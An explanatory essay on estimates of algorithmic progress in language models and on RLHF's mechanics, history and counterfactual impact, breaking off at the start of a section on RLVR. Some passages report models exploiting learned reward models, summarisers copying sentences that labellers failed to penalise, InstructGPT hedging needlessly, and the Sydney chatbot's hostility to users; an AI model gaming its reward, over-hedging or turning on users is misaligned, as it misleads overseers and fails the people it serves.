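Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute openly available image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Moore's law alone would have cut the cost of that training 11-fold over the same period. Some of the reduction in compute came from fewer passes through the training images and some from less arithmetic in each pass. The factor of 44 is partly due to AlexNet's slightly wasteful training. If its designers had stopped after 62 passes, the factor would have been 30.

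*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, relies mostly on published results. They collected the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, then fitted a version of the Chinchilla scaling law with one addition. The formula treats a model published in year Y as if it had more parameters and more data than it really had:

effective N = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀))

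effective D = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which methods improve. Because compute is roughly 6ND, effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b. After trying about 90 variants of the formula, Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. That makes a + b about 1.04, which multiplies effective compute by about 2.8 each year.

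The estimate is imprecise. The first version of the paper has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the published version has a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023. Developers' training compute grew about a millionfold in the same period, so it contributed more. A Shapley calculation assigned 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute and data, and 5–40% to better methods. The methods' share seems to have fallen. In the published version, more efficient use of data explains 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 one, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

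Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in a direct comparison. Early researchers didn't train with 2023's compute, so the figure depends on an estimate of how a 2014 method would have performed with it. Parker Whitfill also objected that developers with more compute may have better methods, in which case the formula can attribute the effect of one to the other. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho conceded that the true growth rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower, and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

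### What the transformer was worth

Before the transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each token it calculates what to erase from the memory, what to add and what to pass on. To use a name from the top of a page at the bottom, it has to keep that name in memory through hundreds of updates.

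A transformer keeps every earlier token available and calculates how relevant each one is to the token it is working on. The number of these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so long texts take a lot of computation. But during training the network can process all the tokens at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The published version raises the estimate to 9.6. Gundlach and colleagues, however, attribute a figure of 60 to them. It probably comes from a passage in which Ho and colleagues quote Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. That comparison includes any other improvements made over those three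 years, so it doesn't estimate what the architecture alone contributed.

The lower figures are also biased. The formula behind them assumes that the transformer cuts the loss by the same percentage at every scale, 5.4% in the published version. Loss falls so slowly with compute that achieving even this small cut without the transformer would take almost ten times as much compute. But if the transformer's advantage kept growing as models got larger, the formula would count that growth as progress over time, as if researchers had kept finding new methods.

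*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses results from the original transformer paper to estimate that the transformer made training 20 to 50 times more compute-efficient. The best earlier system for English-to-French translation took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the smaller of two transformers did about as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, or 23 times less. The larger transformer matched a combination of several convolutional models that had used 52 times as much compute.

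### The gap that widens with scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Normalising the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for AdamW over a simpler optimiser, 1.44 for a newer way of marking the order of tokens, 1.17 for the SwiGLU activation function, and less than 1.05 for changes to the learning-rate schedule.

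Multiplying these separate gains, together with the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7 times. A direct comparison of the modern transformer with the LSTM showed a gain of only 7.9 times, because the components overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76 times, which is still 290 times smaller than the gain to be explained.

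They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, with the learning rate tuned separately for each design, and fitted curves to the part of the loss that training can remove:

LSTM: removable loss = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: removable loss = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

According to these curves, halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times more compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM. The transformer's gain therefore grows with scale, from 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to 29 at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a gain of about 77.

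### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other change whose value grew with scale was the correction to how developers divided their compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues in effect advised increasing parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and tokens in proportion to C^0.27, where C is compute. With Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a developer who followed this advice would have trained a model of about 810 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, nearly 12 times Chinchilla's size with less than a tenth of its text. Kaplan's and Chinchilla's recipes give similar results at the small scales Kaplan and colleagues tested but diverge at larger ones, which helps to explain why nobody noticed the error sooner.

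Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model's budget in 2023. But they used the Chinchilla formula's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had shown to be wrong. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4 at that budget and 6.6 at Chinchilla's.

Developers didn't follow the 2020 advice exactly either. Gopher's split of compute between model size and training data was much less lopsided than the formula recommends, and by the corrected constants, a better split would have been worth only about a factor of 2 in compute. That agrees with the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper, which estimated a factor of 2 to 4. Epoch AI equates that range with 8 to 16 months of ordinary progress.

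### Two changes, most of the total

Extending all of these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives the following breakdown. Because the gains multiply, the last column compares their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023's budget | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
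| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. But at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods together give only about a 20-fold gain over the same 11 years, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law in ten.

The large figures are extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters and the biggest LSTM about 20 million, so the LSTM's curve is extended to roughly 100,000 times the compute used to fit it. At that distance, a 25% error in either direction in the measured gap between the two exponents could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The version presented at the ICML conference in 2026 had a total of 6,930, twice the latest figure. LSTMs might also scale better with more careful tuning, which researchers spent years doing for transformers but have hardly attempted for LSTMs at large scale.

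The two changes' share is more robust than the total, since it stayed above half in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. But it depends on their decision to leave out data and their assumption that mixture of experts is worth a factor of 2 at every scale. If mixture of experts were worth a factor of 7 or 20, the estimates that Forethought cites, the two changes' share would fall to 77% or 69%, although mixture of experts would then be a third large idea.

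Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with Ho and colleagues also uses periods of different lengths. They set their 3,360 against the 22,000 and conclude that a factor of 6.5 is missing, but the 3,360 covers the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, and the 22,000 covers nine. Halving every eight months for 11 years would give a gain of about 93,000, which leaves a factor of 28 to explain.

Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from published results. They call a method compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large scale. Their examples include the transformer, mixture of experts and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. Josephson (2025) summarizes the work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and credits such methods with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On the logarithmic scale used above, Sanderson and colleagues' estimates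 imply 86–89%, very close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure.

Their experiments are less convincing. They tested several methods in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Sparse attention doubled the compute required in the smaller model but raised it only slightly in the larger one. This fits the idea that sparse attention needs scale, but it wasn't an advantage at either size. Three methods they had classed as independent of compute had a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and only 1.8 in the larger, which suggests that these methods do depend on scale, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

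### Better data

Perhaps something other than algorithms explains the missing factor. Ho noticed in his post for Epoch AI that his current best guess for progress, tenfold a year, implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most algorithmic progress to better training data. He argues that Qwen3, a Chinese open model, has practically the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better because its developers replaced random web pages with text aimed at the tasks models are tested on. Much of that text is synthetic, meaning other models wrote it. He offered this as a judgement from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new architectures on old and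 new data with the same compute.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7.

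They describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains seem to overlap. Multiplying the two gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44, but going from the oldest recipe and data to the newest gained 1.57 times a year, or only 15 times over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same shortfall among architectural components.

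The advantage of better data may also shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so filtering out poor text helps it a lot, while a large one can absorb almost any text and loses more from having to repeat a small dataset. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, concludes that filtering eventually does harm and that a developer with enough compute should not filter at all. By contrast, this small-scale test understates the value of recipes. Patel and Han point out that much of the work on recipes went into keeping very large training runs from failing, which saves nothing in a run small enough to succeed anyway.

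Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), adds that gains from using data better can be mistaken for gains from better data. Andrej Karpathy used a newer dataset to match the smallest GPT-2 on one benchmark with about a tenth of the training tokens. But OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text ten or more times, and models learn less from repeated text than from new text. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, was worth a factor of 2 to 4.

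### Why yearly rates run from 1.3 to 60

The highest estimates come from comparing recent models. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the paper finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line to their compute and release dates. Its median estimate across levels is that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, and its weighted average is 60-fold.

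This measures how fast other developers catch up with a level somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. They can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which distillation depends on. The figures also include gains from post-training. Trend lines based on so few models can also be absurdly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

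Efficiency has improved much more slowly for small models. Gundlach analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible. All entrants use the same data and the same eight chips. He estimates that efficiency at this scale grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total.

The speedrun is the best evidence that small ideas add up, because none of the winning changes was as large as the transformer. It implies a gain of 6.8 for 2019 to 2023, compared with 2.9 from the laboratory experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some real improvements, and also that some of the contestants' tricks work only for the speedrun's loss and model size. The contest's founder expects that some of the tricks won't scale to larger models. Still, when the contestants'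 methods were used to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were only slightly smaller.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Compute to match AlexNet on photographs |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | Compute to reach a given loss, fitted across models of all sizes |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Gain over an LSTM as budgets grow |
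| The same, with compute fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 | Gain over an LSTM in small models |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | Benchmark scores of small models, with new data and recipes |
| Gundlach, 2019–2026 | 1.6 | Fixed loss, data and model size |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | Cheapest way to match an existing model, including post-training |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | All training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 |

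Most of these figures can be right at the same time. The rates below 2 are useful for predicting how much better next year's model will be on a fixed, modest budget, while MIRI's rate is useful for predicting how soon a rival can copy today's best model. Neither can be used to predict how fast new methods will improve a leading developer's largest model, because no public experiment has compared old and new methods at that scale.

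Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, uses this distinction to dispute the eight-month halving. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he argues that the halving is mostly an artefact of two old changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, becoming more valuable with scale. Their growing value appears in the fitted formula as a stream of new changes. He thinks these two mattered a great deal, and that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have together been worth less than a factor of 10.

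As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the chips more fully, and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and didn't measure them.

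Byrnes also doubts Dario Amodei's estimate that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years. He suspects double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they sit idle more often, and then writes software to restore the old efficiency, it may record the fix as algorithmic progress even though the net change was more compute. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. Amodei may also be including better data, and he offered his figure as the current rate, not as an average over seven years.

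Byrnes's explanation fits the most recent period poorly. Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his post even though training compute didn't grow much, and a method whose value rises with compute can't explain that. Better data and post-training are more likely causes.

### Large because compute grew

In Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer was worth about three doublings of compute, which a few years of cheaper chips would have matched. If their extrapolation is roughly right, the transformer became worth hundreds of times more compute because the compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. The gains from smaller improvements did not grow in the same way, so they look minor beside the transformer's in 2023, even though the difference was modest at the start.

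This is close to what Sutton would predict. An LSTM builds in the strong assumption that words should be read in order and everything carried forward in a fixed memory. The transformer drops this assumption, and its advantage grows with compute. But the same result is evidence against the view that more compute would have been enough. According to the fitted curves, a developer who kept the LSTM would have needed 31,000 times more compute to get the same improvement that a transformer gets with 1,700 times more.

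If compute grew more slowly, measured algorithmic progress would therefore probably slow too, and it might also become harder to find new ideas whose value grows with scale. Josephson argues that researchers need a lot of compute to recognise such ideas, since they can look useless or even harmful in small experiments. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a leading laboratory's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most university groups can use.

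## How large a shift RLHF was

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It was one of the most visible changes in training between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Guesses about its effect range from a few days of AI progress to ten billion dollars of extra investment.

### How RLHF works

A base model continues text, whether or not that means doing what the text asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, which could plausibly come next on a web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story.

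1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a score that predicted these rankings.
3. The language model practised on 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

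The reward model turns scores into predictions with this formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers a. If r(a) is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. Training minimises −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.31 if the reward model scored the preferred answer 1 higher and 1.31 if it scored it 1 lower.

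In the third step, the language model is rewarded for high scores but pays a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

reward = r(x, y) − β · ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23. The reward model has only learned from fairly ordinary answers, so its scores for strange ones are unreliable, and without the penalty the language model may find strange answers that it overrates.

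The best model under this rule gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β). RLHF therefore reweights answers that the model could already produce, and an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Solving the formula for r gives β · ln(π/π₀) plus a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method, which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

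### From backflips to chatbots

RLHF began with tasks where people can recognise success but can't easily specify it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. A program trained on 700 of these comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robot tasks, without access to the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

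The program was also tested on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each. It improved a great deal on most but never got past the first level of Qbert. In a driving game it beat a standard method that was trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The team also found that feedback had to continue throughout training. When the reward model learned only from early clips, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

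Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. After 5,000 choices, people preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when it was tuned for positive sentiment and 86% of the time when it was tuned for vivid description.

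Training the models to summarise took 60,000 choices by labellers and went less well. The models became "smart copiers" that reproduced whole sentences from the source. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they could easily check a copied sentence. They liked these summaries better than human-written ones, but no better than the first three sentences of the text.

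For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their labellers and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better still. Longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at that size. After correcting for length, labellers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

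InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They preferred it 73% of the time to a version whose training had stopped after supervised fine-tuning, which is a reward difference of 1 by the formula above. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

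These gains took little compute compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day. RLHF took 60 and supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, together 1.8% of the pretraining compute. This comparison excludes the wages of about 40 contractors.

### The answer depends on the yardstick

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 as a compute-equivalent gain. Measured by raters' preferences, the improvement from supervised fine-tuning was greater than that from making the model 30 times larger, and RLHF then added more than making it another 130 times larger. Multiplying these two factors gives a combined gain of more than 3,900 times.

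Taken literally, this means a model like GPT-3 would need about 5 trillion parameters to match the smallest InstructGPT. Nobody trained such a model, so the figure assumes that the two gains multiply, and earlier ablations showed how misleading that assumption can be. Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic, since it is based on raters' preferences, which the reinforcement learning had optimised. They also warn that a high gain can mean only that more pretraining hardly helps. That probably applies here, because a larger base model gets better at continuing a web page, and the best continuation of one request may still be another request.

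The gains are much smaller on benchmarks. The smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on three, one about truthfulness and two about summaries, which is a gain of more than 130. On many others, Davidson and colleagues found little or no improvement. Some scores fell, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", and they recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

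OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, showed the same pattern. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. Some scores rose and others fell. Its score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while its math score on the SAT, a test for college applicants, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

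Measured by pretraining loss, RLHF is no improvement. Pretraining has already adjusted the parameters to predict text as well as possible, so changing them for another purpose usually makes the predictions slightly worse. Even within post-training, loss did not reliably predict what people liked. During InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning, loss on unseen examples began to rise after one pass through the data, but raters preferred models that had trained for longer.

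These results all make sense if RLHF mostly changes which of its abilities a model uses. A multiple-choice question already shows what kind of answer is needed, so there is little for RLHF to fix. A customer's open-ended request is much easier to misunderstand, so RLHF can help more.

Other methods for improving a finished model also gave large gains on some tasks and none on others. The table shows some of Davidson and colleagues' estimates.

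| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Putting worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tasks, about 2 on some others | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times as much |
| Training it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | Unchanged |
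| Generating 100 solutions and letting a second model choose | More than 26 on mathematics problems | 200 times as much |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on easier science and mathematics tests, more than 67 on harder ones | Unchanged |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | Unchanged |

Most of these methods needed either no extra training or less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. The estimated gains are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They also estimate that InstructGPT's extra training used 0.31% as much compute as pretraining, which is too low according to OpenAI's figures. Their estimate counts the text that the model trained on but apparently leaves out other computation, such as generating the answers.

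### What a thousand examples can do

If RLHF mainly brings out abilities that a model already has, a simpler method might do the same. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. On 300 new prompts, people judged the model's answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time.

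Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

LIMA is good evidence that a model can learn to act as an assistant from very little data, but weaker evidence that RLHF adds nothing. The models compared had different base models, so a better base could have made up for worse post-training, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether adding RLHF to LIMA helped. People strictly preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. LIMA also gave unsafe responses to 6 of 30 sensitive prompts, and was more likely to do so when the harmful purpose was only implied.

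Later work supports part of the hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that a model's style stops improving after about 100 examples, while its reasoning keeps improving with more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the length of the added program needed to make a model perform well. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (just over a kilobyte) barely improved the results, so the model's abilities had become very easy to access. But post-training also raised a small open model's best achievable mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is more than a change of style. The post-training included methods other than RLHF, which may have produced this gain.

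### Preference training by 2026

Most leading developers had adopted RLHF by 2023, so it counts as a paradigm shift under the working definition. It has since become one training stage among several. For example, Amazon's Rufus-Air started as an open base model with 106 billion parameters, then went through supervised fine-tuning, six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, following instructions and using tools, and finally RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each stage.

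Amazon put RLHF last because a model can exploit a learned reward more easily than a program that checks its answers, and a late stage gives it less time to do so. Amazon collected no new human judgements for this stage. RLHF raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test in which another model judges the answers, from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. On three tests of web search, one score fell from 54.0% to 51.4% and the other two barely changed. Four years after InstructGPT, RLHF was still improving the qualities that judges prefer and doing little for other skills.

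Some developers leave out RLHF. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, says that preference training shapes "taste well and correctness poorly" and is often missing from work on reasoning and agents. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose RLVR instead because a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so they didn't need a noisy reward model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers who use RLHF in products now keep updating the preference data and the reward model, and can replace some human judgements with a language model's, at the risk of copying that model's biases.

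### What would have happened without RLHF

A method can produce a large gain without much changing the course of AI, because someone else might have found it soon afterwards, or another method might have worked nearly as well. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments, applied this reasoning to his own work in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had worked on RLHF to make AI safer, but critics thought it had sped up dangerous progress by making AI more profitable.

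An estimate of how much the early work on RLHF sped up AI progress depends on what would have replaced the method, how much later RLHF would have arrived without that work, and how much the difference mattered to the whole field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RLHF makes AI progress 5% faster, that the best substitute gives 80% of the benefit, and that RLHF would have arrived a year later without the early work. The early work then brings later progress forward by 365 × 0.05 × 0.2 days, or less than four. With no substitute and a three-year delay, the figure would be about 55 days.

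Christiano wrote that imitation learning, as in supervised fine-tuning, works "nearly as well" as RLHF, and that cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems. He also thought others would have developed RLHF before long. In a reply under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had made AI progress a few tenths of a percent faster during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

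The main objection came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in AI investment. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Habryka also doubted that others would have done the work soon. Apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had built an RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

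Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a stronger base model than GPT-3 and a convenient chat window, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also argued that too many other things had contributed to the investment, including transformers, GPT-3 and decisions at Google and Microsoft. If each got credit on the same scale, the total would far exceed the actual investment.

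Part of this disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of total AI investment in 2023, so his $10 billion was only 2–5% of it. Christiano accepted this and thought the $10 billion might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Habryka thought it would have a larger effect, because much of the money would go directly towards building more general AI. Christiano put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

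It is harder to tell whether imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. The commenters discussed two natural experiments. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano judged the difference real but modest. The two models may also have had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Habryka's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for its hostility to users. He took it as a test of the next best method after RLHF and called the result "economically unviable". But his argument relied on Gwern Branwen's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF.

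InstructGPT is better evidence than either, and it supports Habryka's view. Raters preferred the full method to supervised fine-tuning alone 73% of the time, with the same base model. LIMA supports Christiano's, because fine-tuning on 1,000 examples was enough to produce a model that could compete with text-davinci-003. I think imitation could have produced a popular but less reliable chatbot, and that RLHF probably brought progress forward by weeks at most.

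Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner" matters, and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. Because causing harm sooner matters too, he accepted that RLHF had done some harm, but argued that the benefits were larger. He also expected some of the acceleration to be offset later, because without RLHF people would have underestimated language models for longer and then invested more suddenly once they noticed.

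### Whether RLHF fits the bitter lesson

Sutton's lesson is about knowledge that designers write into a system, and RLHF replaces some of that knowledge with learning. In the 2017 robot experiments, a reward learned from 1,400 simulated comparisons worked slightly better than the hand-written reward it was meant to recover. For a four-legged robot, asking people to prefer clips in which it stood upright helped more than a hand-written bonus for standing upright. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on a learned reward to summaries from one trained on ROUGE, a formula that counts overlapping words.

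The instructions to labellers bring back some hand-written rules. InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a simple answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The earlier summarising models copied sentences because nobody had told labellers to penalise copying.

RLHF benefits from larger models, as the Reddit summaries showed, but it relies on people to supply the judgements, which is the reason Sutton gave in 2016 for doubting that supervised learning scales well. Using another model as the judge saves labour but doesn't make the judgements more accurate. More computation can also do harm, because a chatbot that trains longer against a fixed reward model gets more practice at exploiting that model's mistakes. This is why developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and why Amazon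 keeps the RLHF stage short and runs it late in training. A Go program that plays against itself, by contrast, faces stronger opponents the longer it trains.

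## How large a shift reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model of RLHF with a program that checks whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution or code passes its tests. The program is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so developers can train for much longer before the reward stops being a reliable measure of performance. RLVR has raised scores in mathematics and programming far more than RLHF did, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new.

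### One training step

Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360, and the model writes four solutions that end in 24, 18, 12 and 20. The right answer is 24, so the checking program gives the first solution a reward of 1 and the others 0. The training program then compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

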